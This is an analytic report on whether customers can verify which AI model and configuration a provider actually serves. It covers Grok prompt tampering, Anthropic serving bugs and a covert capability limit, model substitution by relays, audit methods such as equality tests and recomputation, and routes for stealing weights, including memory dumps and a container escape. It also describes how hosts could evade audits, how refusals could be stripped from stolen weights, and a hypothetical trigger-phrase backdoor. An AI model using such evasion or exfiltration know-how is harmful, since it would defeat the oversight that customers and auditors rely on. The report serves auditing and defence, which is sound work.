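A company that runs a model can change the model's behavior without altering the weights, so even a perfect running hash of the weights in GPU memory would not reveal the change. In 2025 this happened several times at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and at Anthropic. Neither company blamed an outside attacker, and customers kept seeing the same model names.

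Editing the system prompt is the easiest way for a privileged operator to change a model's answers. An edit can affect every user, starting with the next request, and requires no training or new model file.

### Grok's prompt in February and May 2025

In February 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok noticed an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, blamed an employee hired from OpenAI for changing the prompt without approval, according to *Grok blocked results saying Musk and Trump ‘spread misinformation’*. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out. Users could find it because xAI didn't hide Grok's prompt, which Babuschkin said was deliberate. If the prompt had been hidden, they would have had to infer the instruction from Grok's answers.

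At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about other subjects. In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI said that the change was unauthorized and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It also said that whoever made the change had circumvented the company's existing review process for prompts. xAI didn't name the person or say when the change ended, and the public has only the company's word that the change was unauthorized.

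xAI made three promises. It would publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub with a changelog, as *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* reported. It would add checks so that no employee could change a prompt without review. And it would have a team on duty around the clock to catch bad answers that automated systems missed, a measure also described in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025).

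### The July episode and the published prompts

The next failure came less than two months later. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated code that runs before the model receives its input. The update added old instructions that the company had meant to retire, according to the statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler." The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. xAI said it had noticed the bad answers on the morning of July 8, so at least three hours passed before it switched the bot off. The company apologized, removed the old code, reorganized the system around it and published a new prompt.

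Someone following the published prompts would not have seen the problem coming. One of the instructions that xAI blamed described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct." Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, searched the history of the GitHub files for it and reported in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that it had never been there. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended that the files update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. Even automatic updates might have missed the extra text in July, because it came from other code. A complete record would have to capture the text at the last step before it enters the model.

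The published files also contained a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI had added it on the weekend before the episode and deleted it on the evening of July 8, and many readers suspected it was the cause. xAI apparently didn't think it was the main cause, since the revised prompts that The Decoder printed after the apology included a similar line, now asking for empirical evidence. Outsiders can't settle the question because they can't rerun the July system without the line.

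xAI has largely kept its promise to publish. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credits it with regular updates and lists separate prompts for the chatbot, the reply bot on X and a feature that explains posts, plus text that xAI inserts ahead of requests sent through its API. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba published nothing comparable. The separate prompts matter for testing: an evaluator who tested Grok through the API on May 14 would probably have found nothing wrong, because the changed prompt belonged to the reply bot.

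The other two promises are harder to assess. xAI's July response was slow for a company with a team watching around the clock. xAI never called the July update unauthorized, so the new review process may have worked as designed and approved it.

Grok's behavior could also change without xAI changing anything. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, and some searches returned the "MechaHitler" meme, which it repeated. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation of this and of a second problem, which was that the model looked up what xAI or Musk had said when users asked for its opinion. xAI fixed both by editing the prompt again.

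### Anthropic's three bugs

In August and September 2025, three bugs in the software that serves Anthropic's model Claude made some of its answers worse. The company described them in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

| Bug | Models affected | Dates | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4, when the fix began rolling out | 0.8 percent at first, 16 percent in the worst hour |
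| Wrong characters appeared in answers | Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 | August 25 to 28 | Not published |
| | Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 | Not published |
| Software dropped likely tokens | Haiku 3.5 | Late August to September 4 | Not published |
| | Opus 3, probably | Late August to September 12 | Not published |

The routing bug sent some ordinary, shorter requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a new version of Sonnet 4, which could take in a million tokens of text at once. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its machines sent many more short requests to those servers, and the worst hour came two days later. Routing was also "sticky," so if a person's first message went to the wrong server, the follow-ups probably did too. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

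Customers who reached the same model through other companies were much less likely to be affected. The share of requests that were misrouted peaked at 0.18 percent on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's Vertex AI, and the other two bugs didn't affect either service. An evaluator who tested Claude through Amazon in late August could have reported results that were accurate for Bedrock but wrong for many of Anthropic's direct customers.

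The second bug came from a faulty setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. An optimization meant to speed up the software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. The answer to an English question might have a Thai word in the middle, and code might contain obvious syntax errors.

The third bug involved how Anthropic's software chooses the next token. The software ranks the candidates by probability, keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 99 or 99.9 percent, and picks one of those at random. A full ranking is slow because the model is spread over dozens of chips, so the software used a shortcut called approximate top-k. The shortcut was supposed to make errors only among unlikely tokens, where they would hardly matter.

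In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that the software sometimes dropped the most likely token. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so the steps could disagree about which token ranked first. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, they rewrote the code to fix the disagreement and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate fault in the approximate method for ranking tokens, which returned completely wrong results at certain batch sizes. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact ranking, which was slightly slower.

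This fault is more serious than rounding differences, which only change the model's choice when tokens are nearly tied. It could remove a token that the model strongly favored, including, in principle, the first word of a refusal. Anthropic's account covers answer quality and gives no refusal rates, so nobody outside the company knows whether that happened.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed them

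Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations on a change and tries it on a small group of users before releasing it to everyone, but these checks missed the serving bugs. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token in the middle of an answer may not change the final score. The company also said it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

The numbers suggest how easily a safety test could miss a problem of this size. Suppose an evaluator had sent the 159 harmful requests of the HarmBench test to Sonnet 4 in mid-August. At a rate of 0.8 percent, about one of them would have gone to the wrong server. Even if the misrouted requests had always drawn harmful answers, the expected score would have risen by less than 0.8 percentage points. For a model that gives harmful answers to 9 percent of requests, chance alone typically moves a score on 159 prompts by

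$$\sqrt{\frac{0.09 \times 0.91}{159}} \approx 2.3 \text{ percentage points.}$$

The same average can hide a very bad service for a few people, as the sticky routing did.

Users began complaining in early August, but at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. Reports jumped on August 29, but engineers didn't immediately connect the increase with that day's routing change. Privacy rules kept them from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The token-selection bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could fail once and then work. Anthropic thanked users in *Model output quality* (2025), its public incident page, for the detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs.

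Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers, where the tests could at least include a misrouted request.

### Claude Code and Fable 5 in 2026

A similar thing happened the following spring, in a different layer. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints to three changes in the programming tool and related products:

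- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to shorten waiting times. It told users about this in the product, and reversed it on April 7.
- On March 26, it tried to save money on resumed sessions by clearing the model's old reasoning once after an hour without activity. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The fix came on April 10.
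- On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of answers. It removed the line four days later.

The API and the servers behind it were working normally, so a test of the same models through the API would have given correct results for the API but missed what had gone wrong in Claude Code.

Again, the checks before release weren't enough. The reasoning bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. Weeks of testing the prompt line showed no drop in any score. Engineers found a 3 percent drop on one evaluation only after they ran a broader set and removed lines from the prompt one at a time. *Mystery solved* (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, had published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files. Few customers have that many records or the patience to go through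 them.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it set the service to give less effective help with building frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them. Users would not be told. Willison (2026) preserved the original description, which named three possible methods: modifying the prompt, adding "steering vectors" to the model's activations, and fine-tuning a small number of parameters. All three can leave the original weights unchanged.

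Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. An ordinary benchmark would almost certainly have missed it, and an outside researcher measuring Fable 5's skill at AI development could have mistaken it for a lack of ability. People learned of the restriction because Anthropic had disclosed it in the model's 319-page system card, the document that describes its safety testing. Researchers objected within hours, and by the next day the company had apologized and agreed to make the restriction visible, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. According to Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), affected requests in its apps now go to an Opus model, and users are told which one.

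### Deliberate and accidental changes

The May edit to Grok was deliberate and clumsy, and anyone reading the bot's replies could see that something was wrong. Anthropic's bugs were accidental but much harder to notice because they were intermittent. Fable 5's restriction was deliberate, narrow and designed to be invisible. How easily people can detect a change is therefore poor evidence of whether it was intended. Many users suspected Anthropic of cutting quality to save computing power in 2025, and the company replied that it never does so because of demand or server load. Its detailed explanation makes this more believable, especially since it gave the TPU compiler's engineers a short program that reproduced the fault, although a program that reproduces one bug is little evidence about the company's policy.

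Companies can reduce both kinds of risk with change control, meaning rules about who may alter a live system and how.

**Two-person approval** requires a second employee to agree to a change before it goes live. It might have stopped the Grok edits of February and May if the deployment software had enforced it. A written rule wouldn't have been enough, since xAI already had a review process in May and someone got around it. Approval is less effective against accidents, because a second person can miss the same bug, as Anthropic's reviewers did in 2026.

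With **signed configuration**, a server accepts a prompt, a sampling setting or a routing rule only if it carries a valid signature from the company's release process. This extends the signing of model files to the rest of the served system. It would block an employee's direct edits to a live prompt. To catch a problem like Grok's in July, the server would also have to check the instructions after other code had assembled them. Signing wouldn't help with Anthropic's bugs, because the company would have signed the faulty code itself.

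**Audit logs** record who changed what and when. They can't block a change, but they shorten the search for a problem's cause. They also discourage insiders from making unauthorized changes, provided those insiders can't edit the log. In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers had no clear way to match complaints with recent changes. After the 2026 incident, the company built tools to make prompt changes easier to review and audit, and said it would run a broad set of evaluations on every prompt change in Claude Code. It also planned slower rollouts for changes that might make the model less capable.

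Some security standards include rules about insiders, and some services publish their serving code and attest that they run it, but customers of an ordinary service can't directly check any of these controls. xAI chooses which files to publish on GitHub and can rewrite their history, and a reply from Grok contains nothing that links it to a particular version. To check Anthropic's explanation of its August 2025 serving bugs, an outsider would need that month's routing records and deployment logs, which only Anthropic and its cloud partners could supply.

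## Substituted models and what can be checked from outside

A host can also run a different model under the advertised name, usually to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a host that sells the 405-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 but serves the 70-billion-weight version. A host might also keep the right model but round its weights to 8 bits, or send requests to another version when the advertised one is busy, with no intention of cheating.

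Besides using hardware attestation, a customer can check for a substituted model by comparing the host's answers with those from a trusted copy, having someone repeat the computation, or asking for a cryptographic proof. Most of the evidence about real services comes from comparing answers, because this doesn't require the host's help.

### Model Equality Testing

Even when no one has substituted the model, it gives different answers to the same prompt, so comparing two answers provides little evidence of substitution. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares sets of answers instead. The auditor sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the API and to a reference copy of the model, then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

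The test scores the similarity of two answers $y$ and $y'$ by counting the positions at which they have the same character:

$$k(y,y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}[y_i = y'_i]$$

If $P$ is the reference distribution and $Q$ is the API's, the distance between them for a given prompt is

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}[k].$$

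When the API runs the reference model, its answers resemble the reference answers as much as the reference answers resemble each other, so the distance is close to zero. The auditor can estimate how large a distance chance alone could produce by shuffling the answers between the two samples many times and recomputing the distance after each shuffle.

In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test's median power (the rate at which it detects a changed model) was 77.4 percent against quantized and watermarked models. It also detected a fine-tuned Llama model more than half the time after only 42 training steps. Fine-tuning on computer code changed how the model continued Wikipedia articles, which suggests that an auditor might not need harmful prompts to detect a fine-tune that removed refusals.

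Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint here is one model sold by one company) in the summer of 2024. These covered four Llama models and nine companies. Eleven endpoints, or 35 percent, differed from the weights Meta had published, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's four. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its answers were also less varied than they should have been, and a wrong sampling setting could have caused that. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts that passed every test, and the paper discloses this.)

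The auditor needs either the weights or an endpoint she trusts to serve them. For a closed model, she can check a reseller against the developer's own API, but she has no comparable reference for checking the developer. She can compare the developer's current answers with ones she saved earlier, which may reveal a change but can't show that the API ever served the model that was evaluated for safety.

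### Substitutions that evade the tests

Cai and colleagues tested several ways of detecting a substituted model and found that rounding the weights, the easiest substitution to make, was among the hardest to detect. A text classifier that can tell different models apart about 98 percent of the time did no better than chance at separating models rounded to 8 bits from the originals. Benchmarks were little help either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 percent on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8 percent.

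Asking a model to identify itself works poorly. The models usually named their family correctly but gave reliable answers about their size or precision less than 5 percent of the time, and a hidden system prompt could often make another company's model identify itself as Llama.

The equality test did worse here than Gao and colleagues' median would suggest. For the smaller models, it usually missed an 8-bit substitute even when the substitute answered every request. For the larger ones, it lost power when the host mixed the original and 8-bit versions. When the 8-bit model gave 20 percent of the answers, the test flagged the host about as often as it would have flagged an honest one.

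A host can also recognize a test by keeping a list of well-known benchmark questions, then send those questions to the real model and everything else to the cheap one. Published sets of harmful requests are also fixed lists, so a host could pass a familiar refusal test with a model that it rarely uses otherwise.

Log probabilities, the numbers a model assigns to candidate tokens, are much stronger evidence than text because even rounding the weights shifts them. But four of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025, including Anthropic and Amazon, didn't return any. The auditor also needs the reference model's weights, because she has to run that model herself.

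### Kimi's checks of other hosts

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open Kimi models, began testing other hosts of its models after users complained about them. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests in which the model may call a tool, such as a search function. It measures how closely the host's decisions to call a tool match those of Moonshot's own API, and how many calls have the right format.

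In November 2025, Moonshot's API averaged 84 percent when its runs of one version of Kimi K2 were compared with each other, and the company set the passing mark for outside hosts at 80 percent. Ten of the twelve hosts passed. The other two, Groq and Nebius, scored 69.5 and 50.6 percent.

A low format score does not necessarily mean that a host swapped the model. Only about 72 percent of Together's and Baseten's tool calls had the right format, but Moonshot got similar results when it tested two free programs that many hosts use to run models, 76 percent with vLLM and 73 percent with SGLang. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends newer versions of Kimi's chat template, the file that arranges a conversation into the format the model expects. Moonshot's API had also been quietly correcting the labels on earlier tool calls before the model saw them. A host running exactly the right weights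 could therefore fail because it lacked a processing step outside the model.

Moonshot replaced this test with a broader set when it released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes differences between hosts as widespread and attributes many of the early complaints to wrong sampling settings. The full set of tests takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. It covers images, mathematics, tool calls and programming but doesn't measure refusals, so a host could pass while running a model that no longer refuses harmful requests.

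### Relays in 2026

Relays are companies that resell access to other companies' models, often at a discount or in countries where the developer doesn't sell. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 relays in the code behind 187 research papers. They audited three of them, covering 24 endpoints, with a program that identifies a model from its answers to selected questions. Eleven endpoints appeared to serve a different model from the one advertised. The model that two relays sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In tests on servers whose models were known, the program wrongly flagged 3 percent of those running the advertised model and missed 5 percent of the substitutes. The equality test missed 19 percent of the substitutes.

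They also ran safety tests, including one with a jailbreak that disguises a request by reversing its characters. Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness, where higher is worse, and the three relays scored about 0.67. A researcher who had used a relay would have reported that Google's model was safer than it is.

The identification program had matched all three of those endpoints to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correct model. Yet their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37 percent, compared with 84 percent through Google. Either the program misidentified all three, or the relays were doing something else that made the answers much worse. Either way, the published evaluations of Gemini would have been a poor guide to these services.

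*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. It used questions that the real models answer correctly and cheaper models tend to get wrong. Seven of the ten discount relays, and two of the ten that charged full price or more, differed from the official API on at least one model. With so few relays, the gap between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). In the worst case, the model one relay sold as Opus 5 got 41 percent right, with refusals counted as wrong, while Anthropic's API got everything right.

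When Wu and colleagues repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 results had changed. Some of those changes may be noise, since nobody measured how often an honest service would gain or lose a flag. Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. They may have been adding long hidden instructions or inflating the count, and a customer can't tell which.

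Tests of this kind have become very cheap. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to make trivial choices, such as picking a number or a color, because models differ in which answers they give most often. The auditor sends five such prompts 50 times each and compares how often each answer appears with stored counts from a trusted endpoint. For the four models whose costs they calculated, an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents and was correct more than 99.5 percent of the time. *KBF* (2026), which uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, detected all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of honest endpoints.

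Those results are for hosts that replace the model on every request. Miao and colleagues also found that, for some models, changing a system prompt or a sampling setting can make the test fail. A failed test is therefore evidence that something about the service is different, but only sometimes that the model is.

### When only some requests go to the substitute

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses the term "dilution" for a host that sends a fraction $\epsilon$ of requests to a substitute. If the real model's answers follow the distribution $P$ and the substitute's follow $R$, the customer receives

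$$Q_\epsilon = (1-\epsilon)P + \epsilon R.$$

Wu and colleagues simulated substitution by mixing real answers from different models. Their test detected it every time when a quarter of the requests for GPT-6 Astra went to Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, but only 4 percent of the time when the same share went to GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from Astra's own family. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers had chosen the questions using the same substitutes.

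Now suppose that a host sends 1 percent of requests, chosen at random, to an altered model. The chance that $n$ requests all miss it is $0.99^n$, so to have a 95 percent chance of reaching it at least once, an auditor needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1,$$

or 299 requests. At 0.1 percent, she needs 2,995.

The auditor needs far fewer requests to reach the altered model than to recognize it. About three of the 299 answers would come from the altered model, but nothing marks them as such. Suppose the original gives harmful answers to 9 percent of harmful requests and the altered model to 90 percent. The mixture would then give harmful answers to 9.81 percent. The auditor would need about 14,000 harmful requests to have a 95 percent chance of noticing that difference with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, even if she knew the 9 percent figure exactly.

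The calculation also assumes that every request has the same independent chance of being misrouted. Under the sticky routing in Anthropic's 2025 serving bug, 299 messages in one conversation would have been closer to a single sample. If the host alters the model only for one customer's account, or only when a certain phrase appears, an auditor using another account and ordinary prompts could send a million requests without encountering the altered model.

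### Repeating the computation

An auditor who can check each answer separately doesn't have to look for a small shift in an average. If 1 percent of the answers came from a substituted model and the check were perfectly reliable, checking 299 randomly chosen answers would give her a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. She can check them by running the model again if she has the weights and enough GPUs.

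A verifier can repeat the computation faster than the model first did it. The model writes one token at a time, but the verifier can feed in the prompt and the finished answer together and compute every position in one pass. Rounding complicates the comparison, because even machines running the same model correctly get slightly different results. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs, even though it always chose its most probable token.

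*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the host commits to part of the model's internal state. For every 32 tokens, the host takes the 128 largest activations in the last layer and sends their positions and values with the answer, packed into 258 bytes. The verifier recomputes the activations and compares them with the host's. The method uses the largest activations because rounding mostly disturbs small ones. To allow for the remaining noise, the check accepts a different exponent in up to 38 of the 128 values in the usual 16-bit format. In tests on three models with 8 to 10 billion weights, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision that the researchers tried and raised no false alarms.

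Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC's thresholds are too loose to catch small changes such as quantization. They also point out that a host could cheat by generating the answer with a cheap model, running the advertised model over the finished text once, and sending the activations from that run. The verifier would find a perfect match, because the activations depend on the text and not on which model generated it.

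Their own method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of tokens. A model gives each candidate token $i$ a score $\ell_i$. Many servers then add a random number $g_i$, multiplied by the temperature $T$, and pick the token with the highest total:

$$t = \arg\max_i \,(\ell_i + T g_i)$$

The random numbers $g_i$ come from a generator that starts from a number called the seed. If the host and the verifier agree on the seed beforehand, the verifier can reproduce the $g_i$ and work out which token the host should have picked. In the experiments, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. When a token doesn't match, the verifier measures how far its score falls below the score of the token she expected. A small gap is probably due to rounding, but a large one suggests that the host ran something else.

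With 300 tokens of output, Token-DiFR separated 4-bit versions of a model from genuine ones almost perfectly. A variant that compares compressed activations needed only two tokens, but the host has to send extra data and can cheat this check the same way it can cheat TOPLOC. Token-DiFR needs only the text from the host if the customer sets the temperature to zero, which removes the random numbers from sampling. Anyone with the weights of an open model can therefore already spot-check its hosts.

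Noise limits how small a change the verifier can detect, since she has to accept any output that honest machines might produce. When Karvonen and colleagues allowed for two types of GPU, they had trouble detecting a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 in a 30-billion-weight Qwen model. Detection was much better on matching GPUs. If both sides used identical hardware and software built to give the same result at any batch size, the verifier could require an exact match.

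Recomputation is useful for safety mainly because it works on real conversations. Suppose a trigger phrase makes an altered model answer a request that the original would refuse. The verifier's copy of the original would assign a high probability to a refusal at the first word, so the mismatch would be obvious. But the verifier would find it only if that conversation was among those checked, and someone would have to let the verifier read it.

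*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes TOPLOC in use. The project trained a model with the help of untrusted computers and checked a random sample of their work. The computers' owners had to commit to every batch without knowing which ones would be checked, and they lost money for invalid work. A commercial host could face similar terms. For a closed model, though, the verifier would have to be the developer or someone the developer trusts with the weights, and the developer's customers still couldn't check anything themselves.

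### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof would let a customer check a closed model without seeing its weights. The host first publishes a commitment, a short string that, like a hash, fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, the host sends a proof that running the committed weights on the given input produces that output. Faking a valid proof for a different computation would be infeasible. The customer can check every answer using the commitment and the proof, so she doesn't have to rely on sampling.

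The obstacle is the time the host needs to produce a proof. The table shows this time for one pass through a model. The measurements come from different hardware and don't all cover the same operations, so they are only a rough guide to progress.

| System | Model | Weights | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 388 seconds |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2 13B | 13 billion | 803 seconds |
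| DeepProve (measured in 2026) | GPT-2 Large, 16 tokens | 0.8 billion | 526 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | Smallest tested, 512 tokens | 0.125 billion | 16 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | Largest tested, 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reports the figure for Llama 2 7B, and Karvonen and colleagues report the one for Llama 2 13B. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports the DeepProve result, which used 32 processor threads. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is mainly about proving how someone trained a model, which includes proving passes through it. Its proving time rose only about eightfold as the model grew 104-fold.

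Checking a proof is much quicker than producing one. The Llama 2 7B proof took 2.4 seconds to check and was 183 kilobytes long. *NanoZK* (2026) uses a separate proof of a few kilobytes for each layer, so a host with enough machines can prove all the layers at once.

Karvonen and colleagues estimate that zkLLM would take about 18 days to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens, assuming a separate proof for every token. In principle, one proof of a pass over the finished answer could cover every position, as in recomputation, if it also covered the choice of tokens. But two minutes of proving for a 13-billion-weight model is still far too slow for a chat service, and the largest models are many times bigger. A host might be able to prove a few answers on request, but the customer could then check only a sample of the answers.

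*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a compromise that requires less computation. The host commits to all the activations from a run, which takes about 6 milliseconds, and then reveals the values and weights along a path through the network for the customer to check. The customer needs only a commitment to the weights, and checking takes about 12 milliseconds. The proof is larger, at 3.4 megabytes, and it gives weaker assurance than a full proof because it covers only a sample of the computation.

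With either kind of proof, the customer also has to know that the input was her own prompt. Otherwise the host could add hidden instructions and prove that it ran the model correctly on the altered text. As with attestation, she can connect the proof to a published safety score only if the evaluator recorded the matching commitment.

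## Copied weights and confidential inference

The methods for detecting a substituted model all examine a service's answers. Copying the weights doesn't change those answers, so these methods can't detect the theft. The copy is the safety problem because the thief can run it on other machines.

### Safeguards outside the weights

Much of a hosted model's safety comes from the programs and rules around it, which a thief who takes only the weights does not get.

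- Filters block some requests and answers, but only on servers that run the filters.
- Account bans stop people whom the provider has caught misusing the model. A thief doesn't need an account.
- Monitoring lets the provider notice misuse that becomes visible only across many conversations. The provider can't monitor conversations on someone else's machines.
- Withdrawal lets the provider repair a model, or take it offline, after finding a problem. The provider has no way to do either to a copy.

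Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has used the last of these points against open models. He argues that capable open models become harder to control because nobody can revoke or update weights after their release. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells access to closed models, but the point about revoking weights applies equally to a stolen copy, which the public might not even know exists.

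Anthropic's restriction on Claude Fable 5 also depends on the surrounding service, which routes restricted requests to an Opus model. Someone running a copy without that routing would get Fable 5's own answer.

Refusals are stored in the weights, so a thief would copy them too, but could probably remove them with the same fine-tuning and weight edits that work on open models. This might take longer with a newer closed model than with the open ones that Coalson and colleagues tested, but the thief can keep trying in private. Missing knowledge would probably be a bigger obstacle. If the developer had left dangerous material out of the training data, the thief would have to find that material and train the model on it.

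To estimate how much harm stolen weights could do, an evaluator has to test them alone, without the filters, preferably after someone has tried to remove the model's refusals.

### How weights leak from a running server

Encrypting the weights on disk protects them only until the server needs them. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), explains that the server must compute on the unencrypted weights because techniques for computing on encrypted data are still too slow for large models. The weights are therefore somewhere in memory in readable form while the model is answering requests.

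**Memory dumps.** An administrator of the host machine is in the best position to copy the model's weights, because they can normally read virtual machines' memory through the hypervisor. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports that administrators can also freely read the GPU's memory unless its confidential mode is on. They can copy the weights without exploiting a flaw or disrupting the service.

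The administrator then has to find the weights in the dump. *DeepFreeze* (2021) did this with a dump from a commercial device that runs models outside a data center. The researchers obtained the dump with a cold boot attack, which means restarting a machine and reading its memory before the contents fade. They located the weights by searching for long runs of plausible numbers. Some of the recovered weights were wrong because the memory had begun to fade, but an administrator reading a live machine wouldn't have this problem.

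Confidential computing is meant to prevent such dumps. In July 2025, Gu and colleagues reported what a hypervisor could still read on a server with AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs with both companies' protections on. Their dump contained no weights, but it included readable information about the messages between the processor and the GPU. They recommended that NVIDIA encrypt this information too.

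**Leftover GPU memory.** GPUs have a small, fast area called local memory, where programs keep numbers they are working on. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (January 2024) showed that some GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm didn't clear this memory between programs, so another user of the same machine could read the leftover data by running an ordinary GPU program. Google confirmed the same problem on some Imagination GPUs.

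On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, the researchers could recover about 181 megabytes of data each time someone asked a 7-billion-weight model a question. Around 80 megabytes of this was weights, less than 2 percent of the model but enough to identify which public model the victim was using. The researchers could then reconstruct the answer with their own copy of that model and only the 4 kilobytes of numbers entering its last layer. They had replaced part of the victim's software with a more typical version to simplify the demonstration. The attack mostly threatens users' privacy, since it recovers too little of a secret model for an attacker to run it.

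Imagination had released a fix in December 2023. Qualcomm patched some devices, and Apple said that its A17 and M3 chips contained fixes, although an M2 MacBook Air still appeared vulnerable in January 2024. NVIDIA and Arm said their devices weren't affected. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* lists the MI300X, a data-center GPU, among the affected products and describes a new mode that keeps programs from running side by side and clears the GPU's registers between them. AMD began releasing the fix in May 2024, but administrators have to turn the mode on themselves, and it can slow the GPU down. In July 2025, AMD was still aiming to release the fix for some consumer cards that October.

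**Container escapes.** Cloud companies often run customers' programs in containers, which package each program with the files it needs but share the host machine's operating system. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives these programs access to GPUs. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw in the toolkit that let a customer's program escape its container. Whenever a container started, the toolkit ran a setup program with administrative privileges on the host, and that program accepted settings from the container. A malicious container could use those settings to run its own code on the host, then read or alter the models of every other customer on that machine.

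Wiz, a cloud security company, reported the flaw in May 2025. It affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7, though it affected older versions only in one mode. NVIDIA announced the flaw in July and fixed it in toolkit version 1.17.8. According to The Hacker News (2025), NVIDIA also fixed it in version 25.3.1 of its GPU Operator, which manages containers across many machines. Wiz estimated that the flaw affected 37 percent of cloud environments. Fewer were probably in immediate danger, because an attacker first has to get a malicious container onto the machine. Wiz demonstrated the takeover without stealing anyone's model, but it had previously used similar escapes to reach customer data at DigitalOcean and at Replicate, the host that labels its deployments with hashes.

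Researchers keep finding flaws in the same toolkit. Wiz disclosed one in 2024, and a contestant at the Pwn2Own hacking competition exploited the toolkit with a single bug in May 2026 (Zero Day Initiative, 2026). Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists a flaw published that July, possibly the bug used at Pwn2Own, with a severity of 8.5 out of 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* gives version 1.19.1 as the fix. Wiz advises cloud companies to add a stronger barrier, such as a separate virtual machine for each customer.

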